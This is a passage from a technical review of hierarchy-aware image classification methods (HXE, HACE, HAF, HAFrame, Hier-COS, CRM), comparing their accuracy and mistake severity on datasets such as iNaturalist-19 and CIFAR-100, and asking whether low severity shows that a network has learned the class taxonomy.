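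Temperature scaling removes much of the error because it undoes the label softening on images the network classifies with certainty. If the output equals the soft target for some β, dividing the scores by a temperature $T$ gives exactly the target for $\beta/T$. On the six-class tree, with β = 4 and $T$ = 0.2, the husky probability for a husky image classified with certainty rises from 0.695 to 0.999.

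The same correction makes the network overconfident on an ambiguous photograph. Suppose the animal is a husky with probability 0.6 and a beagle with probability 0.4. A perfectly trained soft-label network gives them 0.49 and 0.39, which a temperature of 0.2 changes to 0.76 and 0.24. A single temperature can't correct both photographs, which may be why the calibration error of the β = 5 network on tieredImageNet-H is still 10.92 points after scaling.

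Soft labels with a small β are therefore a poor choice for anyone who plans to use the probabilities, directly or through CRM. HXE with a small α is much safer.

### When training photographs are scarce

Teaching a network the hierarchy should help most when it has too few photographs to learn the relationships itself. Urbani, Rousseau and colleagues (2024), in *Harnessing Superclasses for Learning from Hierarchical Databases*, tested this with HXE and their own related loss. Like HXE, their loss is a weighted sum of the negative logarithms of the probabilities of the true class and the categories above it, and the weights on every path through the tree add up to the same total. Giving every node a weight of 1 would distort training on an uneven tree, because classes with more ancestors would count for more. On a regular tree, each weight is $q$ times the one above it, so a value of $q$ above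 1 favours the individual classes and a value below 1 favours the broad categories.

Urbani and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 and a much smaller network on three image collections, with anywhere from a few photographs per class to the full training set. They repeated each run three times with different selections of photographs. With small training sets, their loss and HXE both gave a lower average hierarchical distance than cross-entropy, at about the same accuracy. With large training sets, the losses gave similar results.

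The average covers all test images, so adding mild mistakes could not have produced this gain. The paper calls the benefits moderate, and the choice of α still matters. HXE with α = 0.1 was about as accurate as the new loss, while α = 0.5 usually lowered accuracy and sometimes did worse than cross-entropy.

Two of the three datasets are weak tests of learning from scarce data, because they consist of downsized ImageNet images and both networks were pretrained on the full ImageNet. Only iNaturalist-19 required the networks to learn mostly new classes from few examples.

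### Hierarchy-Aware Cross-Entropy

Bertinetto and colleagues concluded that accuracy and milder mistakes are inherently in tension. Chan, D'Ascenzo and Cultrera di Montesano (2026), in *When Labels Have Structure*, report that their hierarchical loss, Hierarchy-Aware Cross-Entropy (HACE), usually makes a network more accurate. HACE changes both the network's output and the target.

The network has an output for every node of the tree, including the broad categories, with one softmax over all of them. HACE then adds the probabilities of each node's descendants to the node's own probability. The total for "dog" includes the probabilities for "husky" and "beagle". This aggregation comes from earlier work on classifying cells, where some training labels name a broad cell type and others a specific one.

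The target runs up the path from the true class to the root. A share $d$ of it stays with the true class and the rest moves up. Each ancestor keeps the same share of what reaches it, and the root takes the remainder. With $d$ = 0.5, a husky photograph has a target of 0.5 for "husky", 0.25 for "dog", 0.125 for "animal" and 0.125 for "thing". The total for "thing" is always 1, and its logarithm is 0, so the loss is

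$$-0.5\ln P(\text{husky}) - 0.25\ln P(\text{dog}) - 0.125\ln P(\text{animal})$$

If the network assigns a probability of 0.6 to "husky" and the remaining 0.4 to one other class, the loss is 0.26 when that class is "beagle", 0.38 when it is "Siamese" and 0.45 when it is "truck".

Neither change works without the other. If the photographs have only species or breed labels and the target stays at 1 for "husky", the totals for "dog" and "animal" never enter the loss, so aggregation alone amounts to cross-entropy with some unused outputs. If the target spreads up the tree without aggregation, "husky" and "dog" have to share probability in the same softmax. Even for an obvious husky, the network would have to give "husky" 0.5 and "dog" 0.25 to minimize the loss, as if the animal might be a dog instead of a husky. With aggregation, it can put all the probability on "husky", which makes the totals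 for "dog" and "animal" 1 and brings the loss to 0.

HACE therefore has the same form as the loss of Urbani and colleagues, with the largest weight on the true class. In this form, HXE at α = 0.5 has weights of 0.22 for "husky", 0.14 for "dog" and 0.24 for "animal". Putting more weight on the class itself may help HACE avoid losing accuracy. But its weights add up to the same total for every class only if all the classes are equally deep. On an uneven tree the totals differ, so the true probabilities no longer minimise the expected loss.

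Chan and colleagues trained six architectures from scratch on CIFAR-100, FGVC-Aircraft and NABirds, a collection of 555 kinds of North American bird. Training with HACE gave higher accuracy than cross-entropy in 15 of the 18 combinations of architecture and dataset, and the average gain over all 18 was 4.66 percentage points. The three exceptions all used ResNet-34. ConvNeXt's accuracy on NABirds rose from 30.35 to 50.74 per cent, which accounts for about a quarter of the total gain.

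Some of this gain probably comes from the training set-up. Each HACE result is the best of six runs, compared with four for cross-entropy. Chan and colleagues also tried HACE at learning rates up to five times the recommended one, but never trained cross-entropy above the recommended rate. Their reason is that HACE's target for the true class is smaller, which weakens its training signal. This doesn't justify the difference for the three architectures trained with AdamW, because that optimiser already compensates for the size of the signal.

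At the recommended rate alone, the detailed results for FGVC-Aircraft still show HACE ahead in 16 of 18 comparisons (six architectures, each with three values of $d$), but the average gain is only about 1.9 points.

Ordinary label smoothing ignores the hierarchy and moves a little of the target evenly to all the classes. On NABirds, it raised the ResNet-50 from 59.07 to 71.47 per cent, compared with 67.90 per cent for HACE, and it also beat HACE on two of the other five architectures. Combining the two methods gave 73.15 per cent for the ResNet-50 and did better than label smoothing alone on four of the six architectures. The hierarchy seems to help, but less than the headline figure suggests.

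Chan and colleagues also report that HACE beats HXE and soft labels, but this comparison is unreliable. They describe HXE's weights as decaying towards the root, whereas in the original they decay towards the leaves, and it is unclear from the results which version they ran. On NABirds, raising α from 0.2 to 0.5 increased the accuracy of all three ResNets, the opposite of what Bertinetto and colleagues found on their own datasets. When Chan and colleagues trained only a final layer on a frozen network, the same change cut accuracy from 79.09 to 64.86 per cent, as might be expected with the original weights.

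The soft-label results at β = 30 are a second reason for doubt. On CIFAR-100, this setting gives a related class less than a millionth of the true class's target, so the loss is practically the same as cross-entropy. Yet with the frozen network, cross-entropy reached 96.62 per cent and soft labels 92.95 per cent. On NABirds, the ConvNeXt network reached 30.35 per cent with cross-entropy and 1.00 per cent with soft labels at β = 30. Differences this large must come from something other than the loss. The HXE results may have the same problem, since HXE also scored below 1 per cent with that ConvNeXt network.

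The closest result to mistake severity in *When Labels Have Structure* is the accuracy of one ResNet-50 for broader categories on FGVC-Aircraft. The paper doesn't report mistake severity itself or any other average of LCA heights. With HACE, accuracy rose by 10.7 points for the aircraft variant, by an average of 7.2 points for the family and by 4.2 points for the manufacturer. These gains at every level of the tree are good evidence that a hierarchical loss can improve broad accuracy without reducing detailed accuracy.

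The same figures give a rough estimate of the change in severity. The total distance is the sum of the errors at the three levels, so it fell by about 22 units per 100 photographs while the number of mistakes fell by about 11, or roughly 2.1 units for each mistake avoided. Sani and Anand's cross-entropy network had a severity of 2.09 on the same collection. If the baseline here was similar, HACE made fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones were about as severe as before. This estimate is only approximate because the family and manufacturer gains are averages over categories of different sizes.

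## Building the hierarchy into the features

HXE and soft labels change the loss but not the network's last layer. Other methods use the tree to arrange the features, which are the list of numbers the network reduces each photograph to just before the final scores.

In an ordinary network, the last layer stores a class vector for each class, with one number per feature. To score a class, the network multiplies each feature by the matching number in the class vector and adds up the results. The score depends on the lengths of the feature and class vectors and on the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 at a right angle and −1 if they are opposite. If the vectors for "husky" and "beagle" point in similar directions, a photograph that scores high for one also scores fairly high for the other. If the features of a husky photograph are slightly off, the network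 should then be more likely to label it a beagle than a truck.

### Class vectors fixed in advance

DeViSE, from 2013, uses word vectors learned from Wikipedia as its class vectors and trains the features of each photograph to point towards the vector of its label. It never uses the class tree, so its mistakes become milder only to the extent that class names used similarly in text are also close in WordNet. On tieredImageNet-H, Garg and colleagues measured a severity of 6.87 for DeViSE, against 7.05 for cross-entropy, but its error was higher, at 36.75 per cent against 30.60.

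Barz and Denzler compute the vectors from the tree instead. For two classes whose lowest common ancestor has height $h$, in a tree of height $H$, they set the cosine to

$$\cos\theta = 1 - \frac{h}{H}$$

Classes that meet only at the root are at right angles, and the cosine rises in equal steps as the classes get closer. In the runs by Garg and colleagues, this cost a lot of accuracy:

| Dataset | Cross-entropy: error (%) | Severity | Average distance | Barz and Denzler: error (%) | Severity | Average distance |
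|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 22.27 | 2.35 | 0.52 | 31.69 | 2.36 | 0.75 |
| iNaturalist-19 | 36.44 | 2.39 | 0.87 | 62.63 | 1.99 | 1.24 |
| tieredImageNet-H | 30.60 | 7.05 | 2.16 | 39.73 | 6.80 | 2.70 |

On iNaturalist-19, the method makes 262 more mistakes per 1,000 photographs and raises the total distance by about 375 units, or 1.4 per extra mistake. Most of the fall in severity could therefore come from extra mistakes between species of the same genus. On CIFAR-100, severity doesn't fall.

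The lost accuracy may be due to the small angles between the class vectors of similar species. In a tree of height 7, the vectors of two species in the same genus have a cosine of 0.86, so they are 31 degrees apart. A photograph's features need to move only about 15 degrees from the correct vector towards the wrong one to change the prediction. If the vectors were at right angles, the features would have to move 45 degrees. iNaturalist-19 has 1,010 species in 72 genera, so most species have many neighbours 31 degrees away.

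### A classifier for every level

Another approach is to train the network to predict the broader categories as well as the classes. In *Your "Flamingo" is My "Bird"* (2021), Dongliang Chang and colleagues found that adding a cross-entropy loss for the broad categories made the network worse at predicting the detailed ones. To fix this, they divided the features into segments, one for each level of the tree, and gave each level its own classifier. This method is listed as Flamingo in later tables.

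Splitting the features works better on shallow trees. In tests by Garg and colleagues, Flamingo's error was slightly lower than cross-entropy's on CIFAR-100 (21.94 per cent against 22.27), slightly higher on iNaturalist-19 (37.23 against 36.44), and almost three points higher on tieredImageNet-H. They attribute this to the splitting, because a fixed number of features has to serve more levels as the tree gets deeper. If the 600 features in their networks were divided equally, each level would get 120 on CIFAR-100 but only 50 on tieredImageNet-H.

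Hierarchy Aware Features (HAF) also has a classifier for each level of the hierarchy, but all the classifiers use the same features. Only the most detailed classifier learns directly from the labels, through a cross-entropy loss to which HAF adds three terms.

The consistency term makes neighbouring levels agree. Suppose the detailed classifier gives a photograph 0.5 for "husky", 0.3 for "beagle" and 0.2 for "truck". The target for the classifier above it is then 0.8 for "dog" and 0.2 for "truck". The term measures the gap between this target $\hat p$ and the broad classifier's own probabilities $p$ by the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

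$$\text{JS}(p\,\|\,\hat p) = \tfrac12\,\text{KL}(p\,\|\,m) + \tfrac12\,\text{KL}(\hat p\,\|\,m), \qquad m = \tfrac12(p+\hat p)$$

where $\text{KL}(p\,\|\,m) = \sum_k p_k \ln(p_k/m_k)$. The divergence is 0 if the two sets of probabilities are equal. It treats them symmetrically, so training moves both classifiers towards each other instead of only correcting the broad one.

The margin term pushes apart photographs from different broad categories. For pairs of such photographs, it adds a penalty of $\max(0,\,3-\text{JS})$, where JS is now the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the broad classifier's probabilities for the two. A margin normally switches the penalty off once a pair is far enough apart, but JS cannot exceed ln 2, about 0.69, so a margin of 3 is never reached and the term keeps pushing every pair apart.

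The class vectors all have length 1, and the geometric term penalises the angle between a category's vector and the sum of its children's vectors. If the children of "dog" are "husky" and "beagle", the ideal direction for "dog" is midway between them. This term alone doesn't bring the two breeds together, because a midway direction exists whether they are 20 degrees apart or 90. If the breeds do move closer, it has to be because the term is combined with the others, which also train the "dog" vector to recognise dogs.

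Garg and colleagues removed terms to see which ones mattered. On CIFAR-100, severity was 2.37 with cross-entropy alone and 2.36 with the consistency term added. Adding the geometric term lowered it to 2.24, and the full method lowered it to 2.22. On iNaturalist-19, severity fell from 2.39 to 2.27, and the three terms contributed more evenly.

On iNaturalist-19, HAF made mistakes less severe with almost no change in their number. Its mistakes are still less severe even when both networks use CRM, at 2.25 against 2.33 for cross-entropy, with practically the same error. But CRM nearly eliminates HAF's advantage in ranking. Distance@20 was 2.55 for HAF and 3.25 for cross-entropy without CRM, and 1.84 and 1.86 with it. On tieredImageNet-H, CRM makes the two networks almost identical on every measure.

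HAF did badly on FGVC-Aircraft, the dataset with the shallowest tree. *Inducing Neural Collapse to a Fixed Hierarchy-Aware Frame for Reducing Mistake Severity* (Liang and Davis, 2023) reports that HAF had an accuracy of 73.23 per cent and a severity of 2.48, both worse than the 79.18 per cent and 2.12 of cross-entropy. Liang and Davis point to the shallow tree as the reason, but Flamingo did well on the same tree, with 81.00 per cent and 2.04.

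### A frozen output layer

Two years before their study of CLIP, Liang and Davis returned to class vectors fixed in advance. They started from neural collapse, a pattern that Vardan Papyan and colleagues described in 2020. Late in training, the features of photographs in the same class cluster together, and the class vectors spread out until every pair is separated by the same angle, the largest that all pairs can share. With $K$ classes, the cosine of this angle is $-1/(K-1)$, so the angle is just over 90 degrees when $K$ is large.

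Liang and Davis go too far in inferring that a classifier with equal angles between its class vectors makes mainly random mistakes. The features of an unclear husky photograph can still lie between "husky" and "beagle". In Garg and colleagues' figures for iNaturalist-19, 59 per cent of the cross-entropy network's mistakes stayed within the right genus, which would rarely happen with random answers across 72 genera. However, equal angles do nothing to encourage mistakes between related classes.

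Their method, the Hierarchy-Aware Frame (HAFrame), replaces the equal angles with angles taken from the tree. The cosine between classes $i$ and $j$ is

$$S_{ij} = (1-s)\,e^{-\gamma h_{ij}/H} + s$$

where $h_{ij}$ is their LCA height. The parameter γ controls how quickly the classes separate, and $s$ is a floor below the cosines. A floor is necessary because not every table of cosines is possible. Three vectors can't all point in opposite directions, for example. Liang and Davis search for the lowest floor at which a set of vectors with the required cosines exists. They then calculate the vectors by factorising the table $S$ into $W^\top W$, where each column of $W$ is one class vector.

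The table compares this formula with Barz and Denzler's on a tree of height 7, using γ = 5 and, for simplicity, a floor of 0.

| LCA height | Cosine, Barz and Denzler | Cosine, HAFrame |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.57 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 7 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

Two species in the same genus are now 61 degrees apart instead of 31, but the differences among distant classes are smaller. Liang and Davis tried values of 3, 4 and 5 on iNaturalist-19, and 5 gave the lowest average hierarchical distance on validation photographs. This fits the idea that Barz and Denzler packed related species too closely, although it isn't a direct test.

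The class vectors stay frozen throughout training, and the rest of the network learns to produce features that match them. Besides cross-entropy, Liang and Davis use a loss that compares the features $f$ with every class vector $w_i$:

$$L_{\cos} = \sum_i \big(\cos(w_i, f) - \cos(w_i, w_y)\big)^2$$

where $y$ is the true class. Suppose the cosine between "husky" and "beagle" is 0.5 and that between "husky" and "truck" is 0. The features of a husky photograph should then have cosines of 1, 0.5 and 0 with the three class vectors. When they do, "beagle" automatically ranks above "truck".

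HAFrame needs some extra layers between the usual features and the frozen vectors, partly because common networks produce mostly non-negative features while the class vectors can point in any direction. Liang and Davis therefore added the changes one at a time, training five networks for each step. These are the averages on iNaturalist-19, where each row includes the changes above it:

| Network | Accuracy (%) | Mistake severity | Average hierarchical distance | Distance@20 |
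|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, cross-entropy | 70.68 | 2.22 | 0.65 | 3.37 |
| Extra layers | 70.44 | 2.26 | 0.67 | 3.40 |
| Frozen class vectors | 71.14 | 2.19 | 0.63 | 2.20 |
| Cosine loss (full HAFrame) | 70.89 | 2.04 | 0.59 | 1.73 |

The extra layers don't help by themselves, so the larger network doesn't explain the gain. Freezing the vectors accounts for most of the improvement in ranking, and the cosine loss for most of the drop in severity. From the first row to the last, the number of mistakes per 1,000 photographs hardly changes (293 and 291), while their total distance falls from about 651 to 594, or 9 per cent. The 95 per cent interval for each severity extends only about 0.01 either way. This is much better evidence of milder mistakes than Barz and Denzler's lower severity, which came with a large loss of accuracy.

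On tieredImageNet-H the gain is much smaller. HAFrame has an accuracy of 74.00 per cent and a severity of 6.89, against 73.63 and 6.94 for cross-entropy. All these networks started from weights trained on PASS, a collection of images without people, rather than on ImageNet. This avoids the risk, present in earlier experiments, that a network had already seen some of the test photographs.

### A direction for every node

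Sani and Anand argue that one direction per class is not enough. In Hier-COS (Hierarchical Composition of Orthogonal Subspaces), every node below the root has its own axis, perpendicular to all the others. iNaturalist-19 has 1,189 such nodes, so each photograph is represented by 1,189 coordinates, one for each species and each broader group. The axes of a class's node and its ancestors span that class's subspace.

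For example, a tree of three classes might divide "thing" into "dog" and "truck", and "dog" into "husky" and "beagle". The four axes are then dog, husky, beagle and truck. A clear photograph of a husky might have a coordinate of 3 on the dog axis, 4 on the husky axis and 0 on the others. Its distance from a class is the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates on the axes outside that class's subspace.

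| Class | Its axes | Leftover coordinates | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| husky | dog, husky | none | 0 |
| beagle | dog, beagle | husky 4 | 4 |
| truck | truck | dog 3, husky 4 | √(9 + 16) = 5 |

"Beagle" is closer than "truck" because it shares the dog axis. The same reasoning works on any tree. A closer relative shares all the ancestors that a more distant one shares, and at least one more, so it leaves out fewer of the photograph's coordinates. Its distance is therefore smaller, as long as no coordinate on the true path is zero. Sani and Anand prove this.

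The theorem assumes that the photograph lies entirely within the subspace of its true class, which means the network has already classified it correctly. The theorem guarantees a good order for the remaining classes but doesn't cover photographs the network gets wrong, the only ones that count towards mistake severity.

Hier-COS can still make mistakes milder. It adds up the squared coordinates on each class's own axes and predicts the class with the largest total. Suppose an unclear photograph of a husky has coordinates of 3 for dog, 1 for husky, 2 for beagle and 2.5 for truck. The totals are 10 for "husky", 13 for "beagle" and 6.25 for "truck", so the prediction is "beagle". Without the dog axis, it would have been "truck". This only works if the network has higher confidence that the photograph shows a dog than it has about the breed.

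In training, each photograph has a target that spreads over the nodes on its path, with more weight on the detailed ones. For the husky, the target is 0.38 for "dog" and 0.62 for "husky". The network's side of the comparison is a softmax over the sizes of the coordinates. Another term penalises coordinates on the wrong axes. Sani and Anand also tried other ways of spreading the target on CIFAR-100, with these results:

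| Target weights | Accuracy (%) | Mistake severity | Average hierarchical distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| More on broad categories | 51.08 | 1.92 | 0.93 |
| Equal | 70.22 | 2.08 | 0.62 |
| More on detailed categories | 77.79 | 2.21 | 0.49 |

The version with the lowest severity misclassifies almost half of the photographs, and its accuracy varies widely between runs, with a 95 per cent interval of about plus or minus 20 points. The table therefore shows a clear trade-off between accuracy and mistake severity, although Sani and Anand say elsewhere that their experiments show no trade-off between accuracy and hierarchical performance.

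The theorem's assumptions hold fairly well, at least on photographs like those in the tests. On CIFAR-100, the cosine between a photograph's features and their projection onto the true class's subspace averaged 0.97. In the published paper's supplement, Sani and Anand plot the size of the coordinates along the correct path and find that they stay positive at every level.

To check what the ancestors' axes contribute, Sani and Anand trained a version in which each class had only its own axis. Accuracy at each level of the tree stayed competitive, but HOPS, their score for the order of all the classes, fell from 0.93 to 0.61 on CIFAR-100 and from 0.96 to 0.48 on iNaturalist-19. They conclude that mistakes become more severe without the shared axes. However, HOPS mostly reflects the order below the top answer, and they report no LCA heights for this version, so the experiment shows that the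 ranking got worse but not that the mistakes became more severe.

Sani and Anand also present Hier-COS as a way to get consistent answers at all levels from one classifier, which they measure by the share of photographs for which every level is correct. On FGVC-Aircraft, HAF predicts the right aircraft for 73.30 per cent of the photographs but gets all three levels right for only 54.38 per cent, because its separate classifiers can give inconsistent predictions. Hier-COS scores 81.74 and 81.56 per cent respectively. This is an improvement over HAF, but a simpler way to get consistent answers is to predict the class and look up its ancestors in the tree, which makes every level correct whenever the class is. On CIFAR-100, that would give an ordinary cross-entropy network 77.77 per cent, against 77.37 for Hier-COS with its own predictions at each level.

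Hier-COS depends on which ancestors two classes share, not on a single lowest common ancestor. It could therefore in principle use WordNet without reducing it to a tree, but this possible advantage remains untested.

### The methods compared

Sani and Anand reran Flamingo, HAF and HAFrame with the original code. The table below uses WideResNets for CIFAR-100 and ResNet-50s for iNaturalist-19. Flamingo and HAF appear without HAFrame's extra layers, which made both methods worse. Sani and Anand label the CRM row as HXE with CRM, but its figures exactly match those Liang and Davis report for cross-entropy with CRM, so the label is evidently wrong.

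| Dataset and method | Accuracy (%) | Mistake severity | Average hierarchical distance | Distance@20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, cross-entropy | 77.77 | 2.33 | 0.52 | 3.19 |
| CIFAR-100, cross-entropy and CRM | 77.63 | 2.30 | 0.51 | 2.18 |
| CIFAR-100, Flamingo | 77.87 | 2.31 | 0.51 | 3.08 |
| CIFAR-100, HAF | 77.51 | 2.24 | 0.50 | 2.64 |
| CIFAR-100, HAFrame | 77.53 | 2.24 | 0.50 | 2.18 |
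| CIFAR-100, Hier-COS | 77.79 | 2.21 | 0.49 | 2.17 |
| iNaturalist-19, cross-entropy | 70.86 | 2.23 | 0.65 | 3.37 |
| iNaturalist-19, cross-entropy and CRM | 70.67 | 2.16 | 0.63 | 1.75 |
| iNaturalist-19, Flamingo | 70.37 | 2.14 | 0.63 | 3.27 |
| iNaturalist-19, HAF | 70.96 | 2.15 | 0.62 | 2.67 |
| iNaturalist-19, HAFrame | 71.13 | 2.05 | 0.59 | 1.74 |
| iNaturalist-19, Hier-COS | 71.15 | 2.06 | 0.59 | 1.72 |

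The differences in severity are small but not just noise. On CIFAR-100, Hier-COS and cross-entropy make almost the same number of mistakes, but Hier-COS lowers the average severity from 2.33 to 2.21, with intervals under ±0.02 over five runs. This is equivalent to moving one mistake in eight one level closer to the true class. On iNaturalist-19, the drop of 0.17 is equivalent to moving about one in six.

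The table gives little reason to prefer Hier-COS to HAFrame when only the top answer matters. On iNaturalist-19, the two methods are level on every measure of the top answer. Sani and Anand's table shows an accuracy difference of 0.02 points there, although they write that Hier-COS improves accuracy by 0.68 points. On CIFAR-100, HAFrame had a severity of 2.21 in Liang and Davis's own runs, the same as Hier-COS.

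The rankings differ much more. Hier-COS lowers distance@20 on iNaturalist-19 from 3.37 to 1.72, but, as with soft labels, CRM does about as well without retraining, at 1.75. Hier-COS has a higher HOPS than HAFrame on iNaturalist-19 (0.96 against 0.89), and Sani and Anand report in their supplement that changing the weights in the score did not change the order of the methods. They give no HOPS for cross-entropy with CRM. HAFrame and Hier-COS clearly improve on CRM only in their top answers on iNaturalist-19, where mistakes are less severe (about 2.05 against 2.16) and accuracy is slightly higher.

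On FGVC-Aircraft, Hier-COS is more accurate than cross-entropy, at 81.75 per cent compared with 79.57, but both have a severity of 2.09. Per 1,000 photographs, Hier-COS makes about 22 fewer mistakes and lowers the total distance by about 46, so the mistakes it avoids are about as severe as the ones it still makes. HAFrame has a lower accuracy than Hier-COS, at 80.55 per cent, but also a lower severity, at 2.00. The average distance over all photographs is almost the same, at 0.38 for Hier-COS and 0.39 for HAFrame.

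The pattern reverses on tieredImageNet-H, according to the supplement by Sani and Anand:

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Mistake severity | Average hierarchical distance | Distance@20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 73.63 | 6.95 | 1.83 | 7.29 |
| Cross-entropy and CRM | 73.54 | 6.89 | 1.82 | 6.03 |
| Flamingo | 72.27 | 6.96 | 1.93 | 7.42 |
| HAF | 73.49 | 6.92 | 1.83 | 6.98 |
| HAFrame | 73.70 | 6.90 | 1.82 | 6.16 |
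| Hier-COS | 72.22 | 6.70 | 1.86 | 6.02 |

Compared with cross-entropy, Hier-COS makes 14 more mistakes per 1,000 photographs and adds about 29 units to the total distance, or 2 per extra mistake. Most classes in this tree have no neighbour at height 1, so 14 new mistakes would be unlikely to average as little as 2. Hier-COS has therefore probably also made some of the existing mistakes milder. In total distance, though, the extra mistakes outweigh that gain, and plain CRM does slightly better.

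Sani and Anand suspect that the lost accuracy comes from the uneven depth of the tree. In tieredImageNet-H, unlike the other three datasets, classes differ in how many ancestors they have, and therefore in how many axes, and their loss doesn't account for this. They expect that correcting for it would restore the accuracy, but they haven't tested it.

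## What a severity score shows about learned class relationships

Mistakes that tend to be close to the truth in a class tree do not necessarily show that a network has learned the tree. Shi and colleagues draw that conclusion when they describe a lower distance as evidence of "greater semantic understanding of class ontology in WordNet".

A network that has learned the tree could have a category that covers all dogs, or it could only treat huskies and beagles as similar, with nothing that corresponds to "dog". Both kinds of network would confuse huskies with beagles, so their severities could be the same. Even the weaker claim, that a network has learned which classes are related, is open to several objections.

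### Related classes look alike

Huskies and beagles both have fur, four legs and a muzzle. A network that had learned only what things look like would confuse them with each other more often than with trucks, so its mistakes would have low severity.

In *Visual and Semantic Similarity in ImageNet*, Deselaers and Ferrari (2011) measured how closely visual similarity follows WordNet without using a trained network. They described each photograph with GIST, a hand-designed method that divides the image into a four-by-four grid and records the direction and coarseness of the edges in each cell. This gives 960 numbers per photograph and requires no class labels. They compared the visual distance between categories with the Jiang-Conrath distance in WordNet, using the 14,791 categories ImageNet had at the time.

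Visual distance increased steadily with WordNet distance. Descriptions based on colour and on small local patches showed a similar trend. Visual similarity and taxonomy therefore agree to some extent without any network training, and a low severity could reflect only this agreement.

The agreement is much weaker for individual photographs than for category averages. In a separate test on 102 classes, two photographs of the same class were closer by GIST than two of different classes only 67.4 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

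Some of the agreement comes from the photographs' backgrounds. Deselaers and Ferrari repeated the comparison on photographs cropped to the main object, which they could do for 548 categories. With cropped photographs, visual distance rose quickly among related categories and levelled off among distant ones. With whole photographs, it rose more slowly among related categories but kept rising among the most distant ones. They explain that dogs and horses often appear in similar surroundings, while animals and man-made objects appear in very different ones.

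A network could therefore make fairly mild mistakes by recognising surroundings. If it had learned only that grass goes with animals and roads go with vehicles, it would often confuse a husky with a horse and rarely with a truck. This complicates Shi and colleagues' explanation of their results, that a network relying on backgrounds makes distant mistakes, such as calling an ostrich a lion. Backgrounds can lead to either near or distant mistakes, depending on the photographs.

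*Not just a matter of semantics* (Brust and Denzler, 2018) provides the best evidence that simple visual resemblance isn't the whole explanation. Brust and Denzler counted how often five ordinary ResNet-32 networks confused each pair of classes in CIFAR-100. They compared these counts with WordNet similarity, averaged over five measures, and with low-level visual similarity, averaged over four measures (two pixel-by-pixel differences, GIST, and an index that compares the structure of two images).

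| Compared with the networks' confusions | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| WordNet similarity | 0.39 |
| Low-level visual similarity | 0.21 |
| Whether the two classes are identical | 0.21 |

The last row matters because Brust and Denzler also paired each class with itself. Those pairs are correct answers, and they raise the correlation with WordNet because they have the highest possible similarity. Removing their effect with a partial correlation lowers the WordNet correlation only from 0.39 to about 0.37. Controlling for low-level visual similarity instead gives roughly 0.36, assuming that similarity correlates with WordNet about as strongly as the paper's combined visual measure does (0.23). The networks' confusions therefore follow WordNet in a way that these simple measures of appearance don't explain.

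Subtler aspects of appearance could still explain the link between WordNet and the networks' confusions. Comparing pixels can't show that two animals both have pointed ears if the ears are in different parts of the picture, but a network can learn to recognise this. The visual measures also give different results for which classes look alike. The average correlation among these four measures and the networks' confusions was just 0.17, compared with 0.89 among the five WordNet measures. Brust and Denzler attribute the stronger link between WordNet and the confusions to the networks' capacity for abstraction. But a network that had learned to recognise ears, wheels and petals could produce the same link without having any category broader than the classes themselves.

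An ordinary network trained from scratch with cross-entropy can learn about class relationships only from the labelled photographs, so learning looks and learning taxonomy are not quite separate alternatives. The question is whether the visual features it has learned match the categories better than plain resemblance does. The answer matters for classes that look unlike their relatives, though it may not matter to someone who only wants mild mistakes.

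### What shuffled trees can separate

Researchers can use random trees to test whether a result depends on which classes are grouped together. What they learn depends on where in the experiment they use the random tree.

The simplest control is the chance level, which comes from shuffling only the tree used for scoring. But shuffling separates classes that look alike as well as classes that are related. For example, it might put a husky next to a minivan, which it neither resembles nor is related to. This control can therefore rule out chance as the explanation for a severity score, but not visual similarity.

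Bertinetto and colleagues also retrained networks with randomised hierarchies, using hierarchical cross-entropy (HXE) and soft labels, and measured the severity of the mistakes on the same random hierarchies. On iNaturalist-19, the hierarchical distances were much worse than with the real taxonomy, and the trend was similar on tieredImageNet-H. Evidently, not every grouping works equally well when imposed through the loss.

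This suggests that the real tree matches something in the photographs, but it doesn't show whether the match comes from kinship or appearance. Species in the same genus are related and usually look alike, so a tree based only on appearance might have worked just as well.

The experiment also changed the training tree and the scoring tree at the same time. Some of the deterioration would occur without retraining, because a network that mostly confuses classes that look alike will score close to chance on a random tree. Scoring the retrained networks on the real taxonomy as well would show whether they still tended to confuse related species.

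Top-1 error was lower with the random tree than with the real one for several settings of HXE and soft labels. Bertinetto and colleagues speculate that a tree tied to the visual world limits a network's ability to exploit accidental correlations, and that exploiting them can reduce error but make generalisation more brittle.

A simpler explanation is that the real tree weakens training where the classes are hardest to tell apart. In the earlier example of a husky photograph, HXE pushed the score for "truck" down almost five times as hard as the score for "beagle". If a shuffle swaps the two classes, HXE instead pushes "beagle" down almost five times as hard as "truck". That helps accuracy, because the network is much more likely to mistake a husky for a beagle than for a truck. If this explanation is right, the lower error is weak evidence of whether the network has learned the categories.

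Karthik and colleagues applied conditional risk minimisation (CRM) with a shuffled tree. The ranking still improved greatly, even though the tree's groupings were meaningless. This control separates the effect of the decision rule from what the network has learned, but only for the ranking, because CRM rarely changes the top answer.

Karthik and colleagues also found that networks trained on a shuffled tree could make more mistakes than a cross-entropy network using CRM. Bertinetto and colleagues found lower errors with a random tree, but they were comparing it with training on the real tree. Both results can hold because training on a random tree can harm accuracy less than training on the real tree and still be worse than training without a tree.

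Shi and colleagues added broader categories, some true and some false, to the text descriptions that CLIP compares with photographs. With the class name alone, such as "dalmatian", accuracy on ImageNet was 58.9 per cent. Adding that a dalmatian is a type of dog, which is a type of animal, raised accuracy to 62.6 per cent. When the added categories were chosen at random instead, such as "seabird", accuracy was 48.3 per cent.

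CLIP's accuracy therefore depends on whether the categories in the description are correct. But a bare list of the correct categories, "dalmatian, dog, animal", gave an accuracy of only 38.1 per cent, well below that of the sentence with false categories. Since the wording affected accuracy more than the correctness of the categories did, this experiment is weak evidence that CLIP has learned the class hierarchy.

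### One network, two decision rules

CRM slightly lowered the mistake severity of a ResNet-18 on iNaturalist-19 without changing the network's weights, so the drop can't reflect anything new the network learned.

A deliberately bad rule can change severity much more. Take the earlier classifier with 900 correct answers out of 1,000 and 20 mistakes at each height from 1 to 5, and suppose every class has exactly one sibling. The new rule always answers with the sibling of the most probable class:

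- The 900 correct answers become mistakes of height 1.
- The 20 mistakes of height 1 become correct.
- The other 80 mistakes keep their heights.

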